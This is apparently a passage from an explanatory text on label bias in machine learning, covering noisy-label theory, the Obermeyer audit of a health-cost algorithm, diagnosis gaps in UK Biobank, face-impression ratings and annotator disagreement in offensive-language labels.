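Error rates can also vary without changing the ranking. Diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose, so doctors may miss more of the doubtful cases than of the obvious ones. Bekker and Davis show that if f is 0 and s(x) rises with p(x), the ranking stays correct, because the product s(x)p(x) rises too. The two-area example did not meet this condition, because s was lower where p was higher.

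Menon and colleagues prove that the order also stays the same under a broader set of conditions, which fit many labelling tasks. The main one is that mistakes are most common for ambiguous cases, where p(x) is close to one half, and become rarer as p(x) approaches zero or one. Another is that the chance of missing a true case minus the chance of a false positive does not increase with p(x).

They also show that a classifier can give the right yes-or-no answers even when its ranking is wrong. Suppose that, for any given x, true and false cases are equally likely to be mislabelled, with a chance e(x) that varies with x but stays below one half. Then

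P(L=1|x) = e(x) + (1 − 2e(x))p(x),

which is above one half exactly when p(x) is. Take one person with a true chance of 90 per cent and an error rate of 40 per cent, and another with a true chance of 70 per cent and an error rate of 5 per cent. Their scores are 0.58 and 0.68. The order is wrong, but both people are correctly on the "yes" side of one half. At any other cut-off, the answers can be wrong too. The Pomeranians don't meet the condition, because the annotator mislabelled every one of them.

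Menon and colleagues tested how much damage such errors do, using handwritten sixes and sevens from MNIST. They first removed the digits that were hardest to classify, then flipped some of the remaining labels at random, mostly those of digits that looked most like the other number. A standard linear classifier still classified 98.7 per cent of the test digits correctly with 16 per cent of the labels flipped, and about 83 per cent with 39 per cent flipped.

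### More examples

In the two-area example, more data would make the classifier more likely to rank the areas in the wrong order. As the number of people grows, the estimated rearrest rates settle at 18 and 12 per cent, not at 30 and 40. With only 100 people from each area, B would by chance have more rearrests than A about one time in ten, and the developers would get the order right. With 1,000 from each, this would almost never happen.

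Li and colleagues studied this problem in active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label next, so as to learn as much as possible from a limited budget. They compared five ways of choosing:

- at random;
- by how unsure the classifier is about an example;
- by drawing extra examples from whichever group the classifier currently does worse on;
- by drawing from that group the examples the classifier is least sure about;
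- by combining uncertainty with the expected improvement in fairness.

The experiment with census incomes started with five women and five men and added one label at a time, up to 200. It was repeated with ten random splits of the data.

To make the women's rate match the men's in their invented target, Li and colleagues had to switch roughly 26 per cent of the women labelled 0 to 1. If a woman's features give her a chance q of having the label 1, her chance of meeting the invented target is therefore about 0.26 + 0.74q. For a man, the two chances are the same. A woman with a 30 per cent chance of the label has a 48 per cent chance of meeting the target, but a classifier trained on the labels will rank her below a man whose chance is 40 per cent. The classifier misranks women only relative to men, since the order within each sex is correct.

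Besides accuracy, Li and colleagues measured the share of positive cases that the classifier found in each group. Measured against the original labels, the method that combined uncertainty with fairness at first found a larger share of the women's positives than of the men's. The gap narrowed as labels were added and reversed after about 80 labels, so a team might have stopped there and thought the problem was solved. Measured against the invented target, the classifier found a smaller share of the women's positives than of the men's from the start, and the gap grew.

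A second experiment used labels from real people, who had marked 1,471 Twitter posts, some in African American English, as offensive or not. Li and colleagues treated the majority votes from an earlier project as the target, because its annotators had been told to consider the context and not just particular words. For training, they used labels from a later group of 170 annotators, about ten of whom had judged each post. For each post, they kept only the label of the annotator whose accuracy differed most between posts in African American English and the rest.

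The classifier was more accurate on posts in African American English than on other posts when judged by the training labels, and the gap shrank towards zero as labels were added. When judged by the majority votes, it was less accurate on those posts, and the gap grew. A method that used the training labels to find the group with lower accuracy and collect more data for it would have chosen the wrong group. In both experiments, choosing examples by uncertainty also looked like the fairest of the five methods when measured against the training labels, but it was the least fair when measured against the target.

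These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens. Li and colleagues built the Twitter labels as a worst case, and they acknowledge that the majority votes may be biased too. They conclude only that the methods they tested fail if nobody checks the labels first, not that collecting data is useless.

### More features

Giving a classifier more information about each person can make it worse at predicting the intended target. The usual advice is to include everything available, since training should ignore whatever doesn't help. In the two-area example, a classifier with no information about people gives everyone the same score and has an AUC of 0.5. Adding each person's area raises the AUC to 0.559 for rearrest but lowers it to 0.445 for reoffending.

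Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give a condition under which leaving a feature out of a model makes its predictions of the target more accurate. Let X be the features already in the model and Z the one the developers are thinking of adding. The condition is that, among people with the same X, Z goes up with the label but down with the target, or the reverse. The result assumes that Z has a fixed weight in the prediction, as in a linear model, and that accuracy is measured by squared error.

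In that setting, their theorem reduces to a short formula for how much adding Z changes the error in predicting the target:

change in error = c × [Cov(L, Z|X) − 2 Cov(Y, Z|X)].

Here c is the weight that training gives to Z. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The vertical bar means comparing people with the same X and averaging the result over all values of X. Because training sets c from the labels, c always has the same sign as Cov(L, Z|X). If Cov(Y, Z|X) has the opposite sign, both terms increase the error.

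The formula also shows that a feature can do harm even when both covariances are positive. The feature helps only if Cov(Y, Z|X) is more than half of Cov(L, Z|X). If it is less than half, training on the label gives the feature more than twice the weight that would best predict the target, and the model would do better without it.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave. The person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. That person is therefore less likely to offend again, but more likely to be rearrested. A model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrest will correctly rate that person as more likely to be rearrested, but its scores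 will rank the two people in the wrong order for reoffending.

To check this, they simulated past and future behaviour, past and future arrests, and the level of policing in each person's neighbourhood, all with a variance of 1. They set three links at 0.4: from policing to arrests, from behaviour to arrests, and between past and future behaviour. They then varied β, the link between neighbourhood and behaviour. The model that used the neighbourhood was better at predicting arrests for every β, but worse at predicting behaviour when β was small.

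Formulas in the paper's 2023 preprint let us calculate how small β has to be. When β is 0, among people with the same past arrests, neighbourhood has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future behaviour. The second covariance turns positive when β reaches about 0.09, but including neighbourhood still makes the predictions worse until β is about 0.38. So even a feature moderately correlated with behaviour can do harm.

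The preprint also proves that the usual advice is right when the label differs from the target only by independent noise. In that case, extra features can't make the ideal model worse.

### Arrest records and patients

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues next turned to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but nobody knew who had actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a chance of reoffending whose log-odds were

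−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ,

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 for any other. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, this gives a 43 per cent chance outside such a district. Inside one, the chance is 31 per cent if ρ is −0.5 and 55 per cent if ρ is 0.5.

The model without the district had the higher AUC for reoffending when ρ was negative, and the model with it did better when ρ was clearly positive. The choice of features therefore depends on a fact about behaviour that arrest records don't contain. Because the researchers chose ρ themselves, the experiment can't show which model is better for this county.

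Their second dataset is stronger evidence because it includes a measure of the target as well as the proxy. It describes patients whom a health system might enrol in a programme for people with complex needs. Its values are artificial, to protect privacy, but follow the patterns in the real records. The researchers trained two models to predict medical costs, one with 150 predictors and the other with 128, which left out past costs, age, sex and race and kept only information about current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

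The smaller model found more of these patients, whatever the size of the programme, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Past costs help predict future costs, but they partly reflect how easily a person can get care. The comparison doesn't show which of the 22 omitted predictors made the larger model worse, because the researchers removed them all at once.

Ceccon and colleagues added label bias against one group to several datasets and found that the resulting unfairness grew faster where the other features strongly revealed who belonged to the group. In two datasets where those features revealed little, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. The central formula suggests that this is because a classifier can only learn how s varies with x. If x contains no trace of the group, s(x) is a similar average for everyone. Removing features that reveal the group can therefore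 reduce the harm, though it may also remove useful information about the target.

### Problems the formula doesn't cover

A label can also mislead when nobody has recorded anything wrongly. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of what they call target variable bias.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the target | A manager's review stands in for job performance |
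| Intervention effects | An earlier decision changed the outcome | A struggling student passes because the college provided a tutor |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only after one kind of decision | A child welfare agency learns some outcomes only in the cases it investigates |
| Selection bias | Earlier decisions left some groups scarce in the data | Courts often refused bail to one group, so few of its members could be rearrested |
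| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A doctor treats patients with worrying heart tests, but the dataset omits the tests |

The formula describes outcome measurement error, whether the error rates are constant or vary with a person's features.

The other four sources arise only when a decision affects the outcome or determines whether anyone sees it. Labeling a photograph "cat" doesn't change the animal in it, but giving a student a tutor may change the exam result. If a college wants to know who would fail without a tutor, a tutored student's pass is recorded correctly but doesn't show whether that student would have failed without one. The formula can use "would fail without a tutor" as the target, but s would then depend on how well the tutoring works, which the exam results alone don't show.

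The formula applies to selective labels if developers count jailed defendants as "not rearrested". In that case, s(x) is the share of would-be reoffenders whom judges released. If developers leave jailed defendants out, the formula doesn't account for the selection bias and confounding that make the remaining defendants unrepresentative.

Guerdan and colleagues also reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of algorithms. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the label as identical to the target, gave the person and the algorithm the same information, and ignored any effect of the decision on the outcome. Those assumptions are reasonable for tasks like counting jelly beans in a picture, but much less so for bail or child welfare decisions.

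Several of these problems can occur together. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes a university that wants to admit the students with the most potential. It uses grades as the label, but discrimination may give two equally able students different grades, and the university sees grades only for the students it admitted. The formula describes the errors in those grades but not what the rejected applicants would have achieved. To define a fair result, Rateike and colleagues assume that potential is equally common in every social group. The university can't test that assumption with its records, because they don't measure anyone's potential.

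## Why did predicting health costs overlook patients who needed care?

Health insurers keep exact records of what they pay for each patient, so medical cost is a label with very few errors. Many American health systems use algorithms that predict this cost to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health systems wanted to find patients who needed care, but the algorithm predicted cost, which is only a proxy for need.

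### How a score leads to extra care

The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex health needs. These pay for dedicated nurses and additional appointments with primary care doctors, so they are too expensive to offer to everyone. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply risk-prediction tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

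The audited algorithm uses a year of insurance claims data for each patient, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It predicts the patient's total medical costs in the following year. This label is a sum of money instead of a 0 or a 1, but training works in much the same way.

The health system in the study ranked its patients by this prediction. It automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For each patient above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor information from the medical records and asked the doctor to consider whether the patient would benefit from the programme. Enrolment then depended on the doctors' responses and on administrative rules, such as one excluding people in nursing homes.

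Researchers usually study commercial algorithms without inside access, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, features and label, as well as the patients' medical records. Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. Most patients appeared in more than one year, so the data included 11,929 yearly records for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients.

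### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

Those counts rely on doctors' diagnoses, but physical measurements showed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 millimetres of mercury higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The team estimated from earlier medical studies that differences of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6 per cent for blood pressure and 30 per cent for HbA1c.

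Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the yearly records but 17.7 per cent of those the algorithm scored above the 97th percentile. Comparing only these shares would not have revealed the problem, and might even have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate what the Black share of patients above the cut-off would be if the gap in illness disappeared. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill, which raised the share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

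This figure measures the disparity, but it isn't a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation used each patient's race and the number of conditions the patient turned out to have, and nobody knows that number when the scores are calculated. When the team later trained a real model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7 per cent of its highest-risk group.

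### Right about cost, wrong about need

The developers trained the algorithm to predict costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. Its scores were similarly calibrated for both groups, meaning that predictions matched average costs about as closely in one group as in the other. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

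But the same amount of illness led to different amounts of spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. The difference was still $1,144 after the team controlled for which illnesses the patients had. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients, but their costs were only 12 per cent higher.

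Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. (These figures are invented.) A prediction of $6,000 can then be exactly right for a white patient with three conditions and for a Black patient with four. More generally, let R be the predicted cost, H the number of conditions, and w and b the spending per condition for white and Black patients. If the predictions are right on average in both groups, then

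E[H | R, white] = R/w and E[H | R, Black] = R/b,

where E stands for the average. The second average is larger whenever b is smaller than w, just as a low detection rate hid offences in the two-area example. Better predictions of cost can't close the gap, because the calculation already assumes that the predictions are right.

Leaving out race didn't prevent this, because the previous year's costs, procedures and medicines already reflect how easily a person can get care.

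In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a lecture for economics students at MIT, Autor (2025) presents the case as a puzzle. The algorithm doesn't use race as an input, patients with identical histories get identical scores, and the scores are calibrated for both groups. The students have to work out what could be wrong, and he gives them the hint to ask what the algorithm is predicting.

Like held-out accuracy, fairness tests that compare predictions with the recorded label can't show whether that label measures the right target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) therefore says reviewers should ask whether the target and label are adequate before comparing scores between groups.

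Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain why Black patients cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have more trouble arranging transport, time off work or childcare. They also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The audit can't separate these causes, but it does show that Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

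### Changing only the label

Predicting cost made some sense. Sicker people tend to cost more, insurers already have the data, and one purpose of the programmes is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes don't reduce costs overall. They increase spending on primary care and help at home, and work mainly by preventing the medical crises that put people in hospital.

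The team therefore trained three new models, each with a different label, on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. All three left out race. The table shows what share of each outcome belonged to the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

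| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it had learned to predict. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions captured about 41 per cent more of the illness and 27 per cent less of the spending. It made almost no difference to avoidable costs, the spending that the programmes are best placed to prevent. The Black share of the group nearly doubled. (The total-cost model's share, 14.1 per cent, is lower than the original algorithm's 17.7 per cent, but the original learned from a national dataset.)

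*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a similar contrast using a statistical test called AEquity. For high-risk patients, the test flagged both cost labels but not the label based on chronic conditions.

Doctors appear to have done little to correct the scores, although they could see things in a patient's record that the algorithm did not use. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. If the health system had picked people at random from among those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The enrolled patients had 3.3 per cent of all the active chronic conditions in the data, compared with 3.4 per cent for the random picks. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9 per cent and the share of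 conditions to 6.4 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, which is a generous reading of these numbers. But their simulations left out many of the human and administrative reasons for enrolling a patient, so they are an imperfect test of the doctors' judgement.

After finishing the analysis, the team contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. The manufacturer found the same bias. At equal scores, its Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its white patients. The team and the manufacturer then kept the features and the training procedure but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. (Chicago Booth, the business school where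 Mullainathan worked, gives 86 per cent in its summary, but the paper's counts support the lower figure.)

The reduction is large, but the test favoured the new label because the index included a prediction of chronic conditions and the measure of bias was a count of chronic conditions. The result shows that the label caused most of the disparity in that count, but not how well the count measures need.

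### Diagnoses depend on access too

Counting chronic conditions misses undiagnosed ones, as with diabetes, because a condition enters the record only if a doctor diagnoses it. Discover's *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data* gives the example of silent heart attacks, which cause few or no symptoms but can do lasting damage. In the United States, a diabetes diagnosis also depends partly on having health insurance, and in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), models trained on diagnoses underestimated people's risk.

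To find out how much medical records miss, researchers need test results that don't depend on a doctor ordering the test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares the medical records of 186,449 participants in UK Biobank with their blood tests. UK Biobank is a research project that took blood from every participant when they joined, between 2006 and 2010.

| Result in the range for | No record of the condition on joining | Of those, recorded within five years |
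|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% |

A missing record isn't always a mistake, because one abnormal result isn't a diagnosis and a doctor may reasonably decide not to act on a borderline value. When the project retested some of the participants who still had no record of anaemia, only 26 per cent were still in the anaemic range.

Diabetes went unrecorded more often in people whom a doctor had not tested recently. Among participants with diabetes-range blood sugar, 99 per cent of those tested in the previous year had a record of diabetes, compared with 39 per cent of the others. This difference arises partly because doctors keep testing people they have already diagnosed.

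Jeong and colleagues then trained models to pick out people with no record who should have a test. All the models used the same features, but some learned from recorded diagnoses and others from blood results. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring tenth of people for testing, the models trained on diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer cases than those trained on blood results, depending on the disease. These figures are for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Among the gradient boosting models for anaemia, a developer with only the medical records would have chosen the one that best predicted later diagnoses, but it was the worst at finding people whose blood already showed anaemia.

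Diagnoses don't always understate illness in disadvantaged groups. In this study, doctors recorded anaemia within five years 11 percentage points more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived, and 14 points more often in non-white participants than in white ones. Differences in severity didn't explain this. For diabetes, however, there were signs of slower recognition in non-white participants once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

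The direction of the error depends on the disease and the health system. In the American audit, if doctors missed more illness in Black patients than in white patients, the true gap in health was larger than the reported gap, and a model trained to predict diagnosed chronic conditions would still underestimate Black patients' needs. The audit's blood tests are only a partial check because doctors chose which patients to test.

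### Need and benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients whom the programme would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This assumption turns a hard question about cause and effect into a prediction problem.

Consider two invented patients. The first has five chronic conditions and already sees specialists regularly. Patients like this average 1.0 emergency admissions a year without the programme and 0.9 with it. The second has three conditions that nobody is managing. Patients like this average 0.6 admissions a year without the programme and 0.2 with it. A model that predicts illness or admissions would rank the first patient higher, but enrolling the second would prevent four times as many admissions.

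Medical records can't show how much the programme helped a patient, because each patient either was or wasn't in it that year. A health system could estimate the benefit by offering places at random to some eligible patients and comparing their results with those of the others. The audit did not include such a trial, so it shows that the algorithm failed by the health systems' own standard of finding the sickest people, but not how much the people it passed over would have gained.

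Equalizing selection rates across racial groups wouldn't solve this problem either. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues examined seven prominent healthcare algorithms and found that popular ways of making them fairer can leave patients of every group worse off. They recommend judging a design by its effects on patients.

### What changed after the audit

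Mullainathan and Obermeyer, two members of the audit team, later argued in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it on a larger scale, in medicine and in other fields. They consider this kind of bias harder to detect than other kinds.

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes another medical case, an algorithm that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital. The plan was to give case managers to patients with short predicted stays, so they could go home sooner and free their beds. Hospitals know exactly how long each patient stays, but the algorithm learned that people from poorer neighbourhoods tend to stay longer, so it would have steered case managers away from them. Some of those patients may have stayed longer because they had nobody to arrange care at home, which a case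 manager could help with. The developers abandoned the algorithm before any hospital used it.

The manufacturer of the algorithm in the 2019 audit confirmed the bias on its own data and worked with the researchers on a new label, which they hoped to include in a future version. The 84 per cent reduction in bias came from an analysis of existing records, not from a change in who received care.

In response, two US federal health agencies convened the panel that produced *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*, which sets out how to prevent and reduce bias in healthcare algorithms. But Cary and co-authors reviewed 109 articles on the subject and found no agreement on a single best way for healthcare organisations to meet the US health department's requirements.

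*RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical algorithms before use, requires developers to compare the scores with a measure of need that isn't derived from the training label. A clinician must be able to defend that measure as reflecting need and not just use of services. If no such measure exists, the framework treats the result as information only, not as a pass or a fail.

Researchers still often measure health by spending or by how often people use services, according to a 2026 review, *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a study of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, checked its cost predictions for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual costs in each group. That is the right test for a model meant to forecast spending. But if a health system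 used the predictions to decide who needs help, the test would miss the bias that comes from treating cost as need, since the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited would have passed it.

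## What is learned when people or language models supply the labels?

Insurance payments and arrests leave records that developers can use as labels. But nobody keeps a record of whether a tweet is offensive, a face looks trustworthy or a chatbot's answer is helpful. Developers therefore ask people, or increasingly a language model, to judge each example, and the label records that judgement. If each annotator a supplies a share P(a) of the labels, and the examples reach annotators at random, then

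P(L=1|x) = Σ P(a) P(L=1|x, a),

added up over all the annotators. A classifier trained on these labels estimates how likely this particular group of people is to say yes. If half of them leave and others take their place, the best estimate can change even though the example stays the same.

Whether viewers' answers make good labels depends on the target. They are close to an ideal label for whether people find a face trustworthy, but only a proxy for whether the person is trustworthy.

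### First impressions of faces

Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who co-wrote the reply to the study of sexual orientation, models how faces look to people. He explains the method in an essay for Chicago Booth, where he is a professor. A program represents each face as a set of numbers and generates thousands of faces at random. Volunteers rate the faces on a trait such as trustworthiness, and the model estimates how the ratings change with the numbers. The model can then make a face look more or less trustworthy, and new volunteers' ratings match its predictions.

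In *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022), Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues used more than a million judgements of faces to model over 30 attributes. Their model predicted people's ratings almost as well as the raters agreed with one another. But they warn users of the data that the ratings reflect "systematic biases and stereotypes" shared by the raters, and that people may misjudge a trustworthy person as untrustworthy.

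According to *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases*, people tend to agree on who looks trustworthy, but their impressions don't reliably match who is trustworthy. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, describe most social judgements from faces as invalid or of unknown validity.

There is some evidence that people's judgements are more accurate when they agree more. Bjornsdottir et al. (2021), in *Consensus enables accurate social judgments*, pooled 497,780 judgements of 3,847 people from 45 datasets. When viewers agreed more, their judgements were closer to what the people had reported about themselves. One reason to expect this is that if two typical viewers' ratings have a correlation of r, one viewer's rating can't have a correlation above √r with the truth. This limit is 0.2 when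 r is 0.04, and 0.8 when r is 0.64. But it is only an upper limit. If all the viewers share the same false stereotype, r can be high while their ratings have no correlation with the truth.

An average rating may not describe individual viewers well. *Face evaluation* reports that most of the meaningful variation in complex judgements, such as how trustworthy a face looks, comes from differences between viewers, including how each viewer responds to particular faces.

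Impressions can also predict real events without being correct, because people act on them. Todorov and his co-authors predicted about 70 per cent of US election results correctly from volunteers' first impressions of how competent the candidates looked in photographs. Later research traced the effect to voters who knew little about politics and watched television. The result shows that looking competent helps candidates win votes, but it isn't evidence that the winners were competent.

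In *Modelling perceptions of criminality and remorse from faces*, Funk, Walker and Todorov modelled what makes a face look criminal. They note that witnesses are more likely to pick people with such faces out of police line-ups, and that courts are more likely to find them guilty. This fits Bergstrom and West's suggestion that a classifier trained on convictions may learn which facial features make a conviction more likely.

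In their introduction, Wu and Zhang shift the target from people's impressions of faces to whether those impressions are accurate. They describe how Todorov and Oosterhof asked people to score faces for dominance, attractiveness, trustworthiness and extroversion, and how much people agree about such things. They then ask whether these impressions have any "diagnostic merit". Bowyer and colleagues object that agreement about a face is no reason to think the impression is accurate, and that Todorov himself sharply criticises the idea of reading criminality from faces. The earlier Cornell study, which compared mugshots with campus photographs, had used Todorov's work in the same way and accused him of shying away from the possibility that impressions are accurate.

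Wu and Zhang later said that their only target had been humanlike impressions, but their revised paper describes the method as "free of any biases of subjective judgments of human observers". In a study of first impressions, those subjective judgments would be the target.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, distinguish the personality others perceive from the personality a person has. Their program, GlanceFace, would give a robot a guess at a stranger's "apparent personality" before either has spoken. It uses the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices, such as introvert or extrovert. They write that the predictions reflect "perceived impressions rather than intrinsic personality", and they warn against using them for high-stakes decisions. For 216 test people, GlanceFace matched the labelled type 26 per cent of the time,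 compared with 19 to 22 per cent for seven other programs.

Defining the target clearly doesn't guarantee that the labels measure it. The labels came from the Personality Database, a website where people vote on others' personalities, and the photographs came from large face collections that include many celebrities. Chen and colleagues don't say that the voters judged from a photograph alone. Someone voting on a film star may be judging from the star's roles and interviews.

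Each person in the training data has one set of votes but an average of 184 photographs. Todorov stresses that different pictures of the same stranger can give very different impressions. The labels may therefore reflect people's reputations more than first impressions of their photographs.

GlanceFace's training also excludes any either-or choice unless one side has more than 75 per cent of the vote. This is reasonable for predicting opinion, but it would be harder to defend for predicting personality, because a large majority can be wrong.

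### Who finds a tweet offensive?

Annotators' impressions can also bias labels for text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined several widely used collections of tweets that annotators had labelled for offensive or hateful language. Annotators were more likely to give these labels to tweets with features of African American English. Classifiers trained on the collections learned this pattern and were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in this dialect, or by people who identified themselves as African American, as to flag other tweets.

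This difference alone doesn't prove that the labels were biased, because the tweets might have differed in content. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which some annotators saw only a tweet, while others were also told its likely dialect or its author's likely race. Annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so at least some of the original labels probably depended on how annotators had read the dialect.

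Later work found that labels also depend on who the annotators are. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) ran two online studies for *Annotators with Attitudes*, the larger with 641 participants. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. These correlations don't show that the beliefs caused the ratings, but they do show that recruiting different annotators can produce different labels for the same posts.

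Collecting more votes reduces individual slips but can make a shared bias worse. Suppose that 60 per cent of the available annotators would call a certain harmless post offensive. A single annotator will mislabel it 60 per cent of the time. A majority of three will do so 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85 per cent of the time. (Some methods for combining annotators try to estimate how reliable each one is, but they too need some way to recognise an error that most annotators share.)

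### Why annotators disagree

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate the reasons for disagreement, borrowed from survey research and psychological testing. When annotator i labels item j on occasion t, the model adds up four quantities:

score = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

The first, μ_j, stands for the item's true label, and the other three are sources of error. An S-shaped curve turns the score into the chance that the annotator gives the correct label. For questions where people can reasonably disagree, Chew and colleagues replace μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, so that each annotator can have their own view of the right answer.

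| Component | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty, β_j | Something in the item that would confuse anyone | "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" |
| Annotator tendency, ρ_i | A lasting habit or gap in knowledge | Someone without medical knowledge keeps mislabelling a true claim about vitamin D |
| Situational noise, σ_ijt | Tiredness, distraction and other passing causes | Someone labels an easy claim correctly once and wrongly the next time |
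| Interpretation, δ_ij | A stable personal view of the right label | One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does |

These components affect a classifier differently. Situational noise is much like random label noise. An annotator's tendencies may partly average out if everyone labels a random mix of items, but if one annotator labels all the posts from one website, a classifier can learn that annotator's habits as if they were a property of the website. Difficulty and interpretation are tied to the item's content, so a classifier can learn the errors or preferences they produce.

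Chew and colleagues tested the framework on an existing dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

The first analysis counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. Errors varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, compared with 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between rounds. Ambiguity made the largest difference. Chew and colleagues write that annotators were roughly nine times more likely to mislabel ambiguous items, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their estimates imply that a typical annotator's chance of error rises roughly sixfold, from about 6 per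 cent on unambiguous items to about 35 per cent on ambiguous ones. The comparison is also partly circular, because they used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous.

The second analysis counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. The standard deviation between items fell to 0.05, while the one between annotators was 1.19. Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on others. They seem to have found their own readings sensible even where others disagreed.

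The third analysis covered 7,710 decisions by reviewers to accept or reject a label, either their own or someone else's. Chew and colleagues conclude from all three analyses that disagreement in this dataset mostly reflects stable differences between people, not failed attempts to find a single correct answer.

The third analysis supports this conclusion less than they suggest. By their own criterion, the variance between labellers and between labeller-reviewer pairs should be much larger than the variance between items, but these were 0.02 and 0.23, compared with 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was between reviewers, which may only mean that some were stricter than others. With just four annotators, all estimates of how much people differ are rough. The evidence is stronger that the errors weren't uniform random noise, since they clustered by item and by person.

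### The remote jobs that a language model missed

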